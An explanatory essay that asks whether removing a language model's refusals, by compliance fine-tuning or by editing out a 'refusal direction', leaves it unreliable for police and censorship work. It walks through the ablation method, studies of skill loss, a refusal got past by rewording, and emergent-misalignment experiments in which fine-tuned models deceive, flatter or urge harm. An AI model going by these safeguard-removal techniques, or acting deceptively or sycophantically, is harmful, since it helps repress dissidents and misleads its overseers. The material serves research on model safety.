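# Whether fine-tuning a model for obedience makes it an unreliable enforcement tool

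## What a government needs from an enforcement model

An enforcement model is a language model that a government uses for policing or censorship, such as screening social media posts or summarising case files. A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Companies train the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to decline requests the companies consider harmful. These refusals get in the way of a police force that wants a profile of a dissident, and one remedy is to train the finished model further until it stops refusing. Researchers have found that roughly this sort of training sometimes makes a model less honest or less skilled in matters unrelated to refusing, and sometimes does little harm. A government that retrains a model for obedience may therefore end up with a tool it cannot rely on. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests,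 and very little comes from police use.

### What police and censors use language models for

The most detailed view of screening comes from hundreds of gigabytes of leaked data found on an unsecured server in China linked to the search company Baidu. China Media Project (2025) analysed a small part of the data. Each news article in the set came with the same instruction, which addressed the language model as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and told it to sort the article into one of 38 categories. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Global Voices (2025) put the size of the set at 133,000 items. Nobody has confirmed who owned it or exactly what it was for. According to Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, software scans posts first, but human reviewers still decide the ambiguous ones.

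Summarising files is a more ordinary use, and democracies do it too. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a language model to add a short summary to each tip from the public, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025. FedScoop reported that the models are commercial and were not trained on the agency's data. Prosecutors in Shanghai have gone further. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, and that their case-handling system now reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the system's recommendation must explain why and submit a form for approval. Ryan and colleagues add that Chinese agencies and their suppliers have a motive to exaggerate what such systems can do.

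The fullest case on drafting is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement repeatedly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns to harass dissidents and foreign critics with fake accounts, forged documents and mass complaints to social media platforms. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan for a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

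Refusals by commercial models are also inconsistent. People linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude to streamline surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude declined to write a surveillance report but produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user reworded the request. In another, the whole surveillance system ran on a local model, so Anthropic could ban the operator's account but could not switch the system off. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarizes both cases.

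Models that a government runs on its own machines matter most here, because the government can also retrain them. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in one province were trying out DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it does not report that the teams had changed what the models refuse to do. The Shanghai prosecutors trained their models on legal documents, which suggests they wanted legal skill more than obedience.

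### Obedience, truthful reporting and competence

A government needs an enforcement model to do at least three things: carry out orders, report truthfully to its operator (the officer or agency that gives it work), and do the work well. A model can do any one of these without the others, though they are easy to confuse because a good employee does all three.

Truthful reporting here means being truthful only to the operator. The officers behind the "cyber special operations" wanted fake obituaries and forged court papers for the outside world, and presumably wanted accurate figures for themselves. One of their updates recorded more than 50,000 posts across Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. A superior who read that would have learned that most of the effort was wasted. A tool for such an office has to produce falsehoods for outsiders on demand while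 keeping them out of its reports to the officers.

An invented case file shows how a model can have one of the three without the others. Suppose a country bans marches without a permit, and the police suspect a schoolteacher called Orsk of leading one on 4 May. Her file contains a chat message inviting friends for "a walk in the fresh air" that Sunday, a record that places her phone 200 kilometres away that day, and an informant's note that she handed out leaflets on 05/04. People in that country write the day first, so the note refers to 5 April. An officer orders the model to summarise the file and assess whether Orsk led the march, and mentions that he expects to charge her.

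A model with its refusals intact might decline to write the summary. If the government has trained the refusals away, the model writes it. A good summary would point out that the evidence placing Orsk at the march is weak, because she handed out the leaflets a month earlier and her phone was in another town on the day. A second obedient model fails to report truthfully. It writes that nothing in the file places Orsk outside the city on 4 May, yet it names the right town when the officer asks directly where her phone was. A third model fails through lack of competence. It misreads 05/04 in the note as 4 May, writes that Orsk handed out leaflets at the march, and gives the same date however the officer puts the question.

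Both bad summaries follow the order and lead to the same charge. An officer who reads only the summary cannot tell which fault it has, though the two faults need different remedies. A few direct questions would expose the false statement about the phone, while catching the misread date takes a better model or a colleague who opens the file.

A model's lack of competence can also help the suspect. If "a walk in the fresh air" is local slang for an illegal march, a model that takes the phrase literally may clear an organiser. Law describes this as a standing weakness of Chinese censorship, where users keep inventing homophones, puns and euphemisms to get past the filters. Scholars call part of the difficulty the "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent its software has to learn from.

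### How a model learns to write, obey and refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous amount of text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Reducing the average penalty over trillions of words forces the model to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and much of what people believe.

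The content of the training text therefore matters. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that found more than three million documents relevant to Chinese state-coordinated media in a public training set. The study also found that several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2025 Chinese national standard that requires developers to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". A model that has seen little forbidden writing may be safer to offer to the public but worse at spotting such writing for a censor.

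A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning changes this by training the model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. In the simplest version, people write requests with good answers, and the model trains to predict those answers word by word, as it did with other text in pretraining. A few thousand examples can change a model's behavior considerably because it already has most of the underlying ability.

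Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model writes several replies to a request, and a grader rates them. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs. Training then makes the highly rated replies more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The developer does not have to write the ideal reply, but training reinforces whatever the grader rates highly, including behavior the developer did not intend to reward.

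Developers use these same methods to train refusals. They collect requests they consider harmful, pair them with replies that decline, and reward the model for declining such requests while answering harmless ones that look similar. Many services also add a separate filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, but an operator with its own copy of the model can leave the filter off. The learned refusal is harder to separate out because it is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar, knowledge of the law and habits of reporting.

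A government can undo a model's training to refuse through compliance training, which means fine-tuning it on examples in which it carries out requests it would have refused. It can also edit the model's weights directly. Both methods change weights that affect other behavior too, which is the basic reason to suspect that more than the refusals might change.

### Deceit, invention and flattery

A misreport is a false statement to the operator. It can come from deceit, invention or flattery, and training affects each differently.

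Orsk's phone is an example of deceit. The model can give the right answer, as its reply to a direct question shows, but its report contains a false statement that serves some end. Deceit here means a pattern in which the false statement appears where it has an effect and disappears when someone asks in another way. The word need not imply anything about a model's inner life. None of the police cases above contains a clear example, so the evidence for deceit has to come from experiments.

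Engineers usually call it hallucination when a model lacks the right answer and invents a plausible one. Pretraining encourages this because it rewards likely-sounding text. For example, in October 2025 West Midlands Police sent a local safety group a report on the risks of letting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match in Birmingham. The report said Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. An interviewee told the police inspectorate that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). Gizmodo reported that the chief constable first denied that the force had used AI for the report, then admitted that the error came from Copilot. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error.

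The group had already advised banning visiting fans eight days before the report, so the false match did not cause the ban. The software was not the main problem either. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the same report, including a claim that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, when Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. He concludes that confirmation bias shaped the force's case and that some of the material had bypassed its own intelligence staff. Officers are unlikely to question an invented claim much if it fits what they already think.

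Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Reinforcement learning can produce it when graders prefer replies that agree with them. In Orsk's case, the officer let slip that he expected to charge her, and a sycophantic model would lean towards a summary that supports a charge. A simple test is to resubmit the file without the remark, or with a remark that he expects to let her go, and see whether the assessment changes. Ryan and colleagues report a similar fear among American civil rights advocates, that evidence tools may overlook facts that favour the accused. They think careful human oversight would reduce the risk, but doubt that Chinese prosecutors will apply it.

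### Whether obedience costs anything

Training a model to obey may damage its truthful reporting or its competence. One reason to expect damage is that these abilities share weights with obedience. Another is that compliance training uses examples of a model helping with harmful things, and the model may generalise from them more broadly than the trainer intended. In some experiments, training on a narrow set of bad examples has led to harmful behaviour on unrelated matters, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training a model never to decline an order might also teach it never to contradict the person who gives one. However, companies routinely fine-tune models without ruining them, and a small, targeted change might remove the refusals and leave nearly everything else alone. Argument alone does not settle how much damage to expect.

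Even if the damage is real, a ruler may not mind it. If the misread date sends Orsk to prison, she suffers for the mistake, but the ruler has to deal with any real march the model misses. There is some precedent for this indifference in Xinjiang, where software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped police surveil and arrest Uyghurs. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions wrongly classed some people as "high risk", and the police had orders to follow the software without question.

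## How refusals are removed and what it costs in skill

Loss of skill is the easiest of these possible side effects to measure, because researchers can give a model the same exam before and after they remove its refusals. Editing the weights directly usually lowers scores by a few percent. Compliance training barely lowered them in one experiment but lowered them a great deal in another. Neither method reliably removes every refusal, and for one military model the serious losses began only when its makers tried to remove the last few.

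### Teaching new answers

Compliance training uses the same procedure that taught the model to refuse, but with example answers that carry out the requests. Before this training, the model's most probable reply to a request to profile a dissident might begin "I can't help with that". Each round of training makes those words less probable and the compliant answer more probable, and after enough examples the model also complies with requests that were not in the training set. A trainer can also use reinforcement learning to reward replies that comply.

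This procedure does not target refusals specifically, so if the examples are careless, the model learns to be careless as well as compliant. The result depends on what else is in the training data and how aggressively the trainer fine-tunes the model, so two governments could both use "compliance training" and end up with very different tools.

### Removing a direction from the weights

Refusal editing, which hobbyists call abliteration, removes a model's refusals without teaching it anything new. It relies on a finding about activations, the long lists of numbers that carry intermediate results from one stage of a model's calculation to the next. A list of several thousand numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 chat models on harmful and harmless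 requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result was an arrow in that space pointing from requests the model accepts towards requests it refuses.

They then tested whether the arrow caused the refusals. When they erased the part of the activations that lay along it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the arrow to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

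The edit makes the erasure permanent. Let r be the arrow, scaled to length one, and let W be one of the tables of weights (a matrix) whose output the model adds to its activations. For an input x, the output is Wx, and the number rᵀWx measures how far that output points along r. The edit replaces W with

W' = W − r rᵀW

so the new output is Wx − r(rᵀWx), which is the old output minus its part along r. Because r has length one, rᵀr = 1, and so rᵀW' = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0. The edited matrix cannot write anything along r, whatever the input. The editor makes the same change to every matrix that feeds these activations.

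In a two-dimensional example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix outputs (5, 0), the part of the output along r has length 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the edit subtracts 3r = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The edit doesn't change an output at right angles to r, such as (4, −3). A real model has thousands of dimensions and the basic edit removes only one, which is the main reason to expect little damage.

Still, deleting r also deletes anything else that lies partly along it. The direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may also capture other differences between the two sets, such as their topics. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the direction means, and that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger". If so, deleting it could make a model worse at judging threats, though their experiments do not show whether this happens.

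After editing, the largest model in each of five families scored within 1.5 points of its original results on ordinary exams in general knowledge, science and school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, on which all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Later studies also find this drop, which concerns honesty as much as skill. The method needs harmful requests but no harmful answers, and editing a model with 70 billion weights cost less than five dollars of computing.

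A single direction does not account for every kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 sets of requests, some harmful and others merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they could not properly answer for other reasons.

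A police force should want to keep some refusals. If an officer asks for a summary of a witness statement and forgets to attach it, the model should reply that the statement is missing. Joad and colleagues found that a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals of all kinds. Such a crude edit might lead the model to give the officer a fluent summary of a statement it never received.

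### Six small models under both methods

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) applied compliance training and refusal editing to the same six models. Three were ordinary chat models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The other three were reasoning models of the same sizes, which write out their working before they answer.

The two methods were about equally good at removing refusals. On 323 harmful requests, each left fewer refusals than the other on three of the six models. Compliance training left refusal rates between 22% and 51%, and editing left them between 10% and 71%. The 71% was for a small reasoning model that had refused 81% before editing, so the edit barely worked on it.

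The two methods differed much more in their effect on the models' skills. Across seven tests of common sense, knowledge and instruction following, performance fell by an average of 13.4% after compliance training and 2.2% after editing. The worst losses were on the instruction-following test, which checks whether a model meets simple demands, such as using a keyword a set number of times or writing more than a set number of words. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.9 before any change, 30.9 after compliance training and 80.3 after editing. Training the model to comply with forbidden requests had made it far worse at following ordinary instructions, which would be a serious defect in a tool that fills in police forms.

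Halloran also tested whether the models could summarise a document accurately. Each model wrote 450 summaries of city council meetings, three for each of 150 transcript-topic pairs, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each summary was consistent with the transcript. The share of summaries judged inconsistent rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points after compliance training and fell by 1.7 points after editing.

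| Model | False summaries: original | After compliance training | After editing | Skill lost to compliance training | Skill lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 67.3% | 35.3% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.7% | 78.0% | 30.7% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 38.7% | 69.3% | 37.3% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 25.3% | 91.3% | 22.7% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
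| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 22.7% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Editing barely reduced the general skill of the three chat models, but it reduced that of the reasoning models by about 4% on average and removed fewer of their refusals. For the smallest reasoning model, editing did more damage to general skill than compliance training did. The difference between chat and reasoning models matters for current systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that police in one Chinese province were reportedly trying out.

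If a police department used Qwen2.5-14B to summarize 1,000 case files, and the model's error rates on council meetings carried over, the original model would write about 307 summaries that are inconsistent with their files. Compliance training would raise that number to about 780, while editing would leave it at about 307. The edited model's errors might be in different summaries, since an edit can fix some errors and introduce others. An inspector could easily notice damage on the scale of compliance training, but only by comparing summaries with their files. In a random sample of 50, the inspector would expect to find about 15 inconsistent summaries from the original model and 39 from the retrained one.

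There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to police work. The models are small. The largest has 14 billion weights, while the full version of DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and a department with any choice would not rely on a model that gets three in ten summaries wrong before anyone has tampered with it. The transcripts are also short, at 800 to 1,200 words, and record people openly discussing public business. A case file can run to hundreds of pages of statements, phone records and abbreviations, and some of the people quoted in it are lying. The council test also includes nothing like the date in Orsk's file, 05/04, which a model can copy correctly and still misread.

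A more basic problem is that only 2% of the examples in Halloran's compliance training were harmful requests with compliant answers. The other 98% were passages from books. Training a model heavily on book passages might well make it worse at summaries and forms even if it never saw a harmful request. Halloran did not include a matched control trained only on the harmless text, which would have settled this. The 41.2-point drop therefore reflects the whole training run, and how much of it came from learning to comply is unknown.

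Another of Halloran's experiments suggests that the choice of data and the intensity of training matter a lot. He trained the edited models, more gently, on 243,000 ordinary instructions with good answers. This time skill and accuracy did not change drastically, but refusals came back to some extent in every model, and one model refused more than it had before the edit. A government that edits a model and later trains it on legal documents, as the Shanghai prosecutors trained theirs, might find that some refusals have returned.

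OpenAI's researchers got a much better result from compliance training in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They studied what a capable adversary could do with gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion weights that the company was preparing to release for anyone to download. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

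This is strong evidence that compliance training need not reduce a model's skill much. It is weaker evidence about police work, since Wallace and colleagues focused on biology and cybersecurity and did not check whether the model's summaries stayed faithful. Their model was also much larger than Halloran's, it learned from its own replies instead of other people's text, and the team had access to OpenAI's training methods. Any of these could explain the difference. The team assumed an adversary with strong technical staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Many governments could assemble those resources, but a provincial police department probably could not.

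### A court and an army

The closest published match to police files comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) turned 100 of the most severe passages in public rulings into 5,200 test requests in four languages. Qwen3, a Chinese model, refused none of them, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 refused 6.8%.

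Editing eliminated Llama's refusals and barely reduced the quality of its work. Three AI judges scored the edited model's translations between 0.01 and 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. Its general knowledge score fell by only 0.7 points, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1. A court staff member who tried the edited model informally also found it wordier.

The summaries may even have improved. The original model softened or left out explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% for the edited model. Wuhrmann and colleagues treat this as a weak measure, because their judges often disagreed about what counted as softening and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. But when they read examples, they found that the original sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence, which a prosecutor needs. On this kind of material, training a model to avoid harm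 can make its reports less complete, and removing the refusals can restore some of the missing detail.

The court might not have needed to edit the model. A single sentence telling the model that it was an assistant at the court halved the refusal rate on a sample that included many difficult requests. Refusals were also partly random, so a refused request could succeed when repeated. A police force that only wants summaries of violent crimes could probably get most of them by adding a similar sentence and retrying refused requests. This is less likely to be enough for a force that wants help harassing dissidents. Editing raised Llama's success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%, so the edited model still failed on nearly half of them.

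Military questions draw far more refusals than court rulings do. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 31 public models answered 221 questions written by US Army veterans. These were questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. DeepSeek-R1 answered the most, at 66.7%, and GPT 5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%. These rates count any answer, right or wrong.

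They then edited EdgeRunner 20B, a military model built on the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its answer rate rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. It still refused 29.0% of the questions and dodged the remaining 1.5%. On ten other military tests, in subjects such as combat medicine and logistics, its performance fell by 2% on average. The original OpenAI model also answered 3.0%, so the extra military training had not reduced refusals. Specialist knowledge and obedience seem to need separate treatment, and a police force that trains a model on criminal law should not expect that training to remove the refusals.

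FitzGerald and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker edits, so their study is the most useful one on how much skill a model loses when its last refusals are removed. The rows below run from the original model to the strongest edit.

| Military questions answered | Change on other military tests | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
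| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Raising the answer rate to 69.5% cost the model little skill. Raising it further, to 93.1%, multiplied the loss on military tests by seven, and editing beyond that point reduced both the model's skill and its answer rate. The losses varied by test. At an answer rate of 79.6%, the score on one combat medicine test had not changed, while the score on a test about the C-130 transport plane had dropped by 16.2%. When the researchers read the failures of heavily edited models, they found reasoning of the usual length that was wrong more often, so an officer reading it would see nothing odd.

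The researchers all work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the military models in the study. They conclude that editing is a stopgap and that armed forces need models built without this safety training from the start. That conclusion favors their employer's business, and their military tests are private, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. The 2% figure is easier to trust because it makes editing, the cheap alternative to their product, look fairly good. They also tested a Gemma 3 model that someone else had edited. It answered 95.5% of the military questions but lost 12.3% on general tests, including 27.8% on the hardest science questions.

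Newer results suggest that removing refusals doesn't have to cause a large loss of skill. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited an older and a newer model from each of several families, using different versions of the technique, and compared 42 edited models with their originals. The average change in skill ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. On 972 harmful requests, the original models refused about 80% and the edited ones about 32%.

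That 32% is an average of very different outcomes. One version of the technique left a Gemma 4 model refusing 90% of the requests, and another left the same model refusing fewer than 1%. When Young repeated the edits of two small models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically changed by about nine points. Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model. One refused 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for his, and its average skill was within a point of the original's. So a good editor can sometimes remove nearly all of a model's refusals with almost no loss of skill, but a government cannot count on this for the particular model it wants to use.

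A low refusal rate also overstates how often the model does what it is asked. In Young's main tests, an automatic judge rated only about 75% of the non-refusals as harmful. The rest presumably evaded the request or botched it. For an operator, such replies may be worse than refusals. An officer who sees a refusal can reword the request or give the job to a colleague, but an evasive or incompetent answer can go into the file without anyone noticing the problem.

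### Decisions that shift when skill does not

Most of these tests have right answers, unlike much police and censorship work, where there is no right answer or nobody learns it until much later. For example, whether "a walk in the fresh air" means a walk or an illegal march is a judgement call, and two equally skilled models could lean different ways.

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for this kind of lean in Gemma 4, Qwen3 and an edited version of each. All four models predicted whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. Each model judged 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, five times over, for a total of 21,600 predictions. Every model read the same analysts' notes and the same debate about each company. Whether a share rises or falls in a given week is close to random, so a consistent difference between an original and its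 edited version reflects inclination, not skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

The edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The market rose for most of the period, but this does not explain the gap, because each edited model and its original made predictions about the same market, and the gap persisted in the weeks when the market fell. None of the four models showed any real skill at picking shares.

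The edited models also used fewer words of doubt when the task required them to criticise their own decisions. Gemma's rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words, and Qwen's from 3.5 to 1.3. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, by 0.008, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. A government could not have predicted the edit's effect on one model from its effect on the other.

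Fafuła preregistered the study, fixing his hypotheses before he collected the data. Of the three main hypotheses, only the shift towards optimism held up as planned. The prediction about low confidence failed because the models almost never reported low confidence. He drew up the list of doubt words after the run, so that result is exploratory. He also discarded an entire run of edited Gemma and collected the data again after finding that an outdated file supplied with the model had garbled the instructions. Anyone who downloads a ready-made edited model could unknowingly inherit a similar fault.

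The result is solid but narrow. One researcher tested one task in one language, and both edited models came from the same supplier. Optimism about shares has no obvious equivalent in a police file. Fafuła notes that the effect could be a general tilt towards positive or agreeable answers. In Orsk's case, such a tilt might lead a model either to read her message as innocent or to agree with the officer who expects to charge her.

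Even so, if an edit shifted a censorship model's verdicts as much as it shifted Gemma's predictions, the model would either block or allow about 122 more of every 1,000 ambiguous posts than before. It could still pass the usual exams, because a bias on questions without a clear answer barely affects the score on questions that have one. To detect the bias, the censor would have to run the same posts through the original model and compare the verdicts, which is possible only for posts the original doesn't refuse to judge.

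## How narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly

In the stock market experiment, editing out refusals made two models more optimistic. Fine-tuning can cause much larger shifts. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. A misaligned model acts against the interests of its users or of people in general. Many teams have produced the effect in many models. Its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the method of measurement, and researchers disagree about the cause.

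### Six thousand pieces of flawed code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and the answers consisted only of code, with no warning about the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file, then changes its permissions so that anyone with an account on the computer can read or alter it.

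The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on programming tasks outside the training set, whereas the original GPT-4o rarely did.

The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to programming. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another came from a user who was fed up with their husband. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100, separately for harm and coherence. After the researchers discarded the incoherent answers, 20% of the fine-tuned model's remaining answers counted as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. One misaligned answer suggested having the husband killed, and another told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. When the researchers repeated the training with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the rate was about 50%.

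These rates apply to eight questions the researchers selected, some of which practically invite a villainous answer. A user with ordinary requests would probably see far fewer bad replies. Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

A matched control model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Similar misalignment also did not appear in models trained to comply with harmful requests, or in models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user openly asked for it. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent the examples seem to imply matters more than their content.

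Suppose a police force fine-tunes a model on thousands of old case summaries in which officers habitually left out whatever helped the suspect. The force would expect the model to learn a narrow lesson, which is to write slanted summaries. But the model might also learn a broader one, to mislead whoever is asking, and then it could give the force's own officers false figures about how many files it had checked.

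The effect was stronger when a question resembled the training data in form. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model trained on the flawed code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. The training data left out those instructions, but the sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model was most misaligned when a question had the same layout as the sequences. An enforcement model that learned from standard forms might therefore behave worse when filling in such a form than when chatting with an officer.

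Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen coding model that had only been pretrained. It too became misaligned, at a higher rate than the finished version of the same model. They treat the exact numbers with caution because this model answered everything in code, which sometimes made it hard to tell whether an answer was misaligned or just insecure. Even so, the result suggests that emergent misalignment is not simply a side effect of safety training.

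### Bad advice

Flawed code was a fairly weak trigger for broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

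Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This makes it harder to clean a training set by reading through it, since a reader would miss the subtle errors. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the answers were wrong, whereas with code it took three quarters. According to Betley and colleagues, other teams have found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

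Rewards can have the same effect as examples. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers, the model also became broadly misaligned. They repeated their experiments on helpful-only models. The helpful-only version of GPT-4o, trained on example answers, was about as susceptible as the ordinary one, but the helpful-only version of o3-mini, trained with rewards, became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version. Starting from a model without refusals therefore doesn't protect a government from the effect, and may leave it more exposed than starting from an ordinary model.

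### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Training examples that give wrong advice about brakes contain nothing about robbing banks, so something in the model or the training process must connect the two. Wang and colleagues looked for the connection inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space, much like the refusal direction that editors delete. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and checked whether the model gave misaligned answers.

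The feature with the strongest effect is most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad answers. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every well-behaved one. Several of the other strong features related to sarcasm.

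Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When it is then fine-tuned to give wrong advice about cars, an easy way to make the wrong answers more probable is to strengthen a character who would give such advice, which also strengthens that character's other habits. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written working of some reasoning models they had rewarded for bad answers.

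A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), looked at the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many were associated with answering questions and giving sensible advice. Strengthening one of them brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Weakening such features in the original GPT-4o did much less to make it misaligned, so losing the helpful character does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment unless a bad one replaces it.

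Another possible explanation is that training may teach a model a broad rule because it is simpler than a narrow one. A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or about everything. Both rules fit the training examples, since they are all about medicine, but the broad rule does not require the model to work out whether a question is medical before deciding how to answer it.

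*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found evidence for this in another 2026 paper. By measures of efficiency and stability, training reached the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one. Roughly, an efficient solution lowers the training penalty a lot with a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps the penalty low despite small disturbances to the weights.

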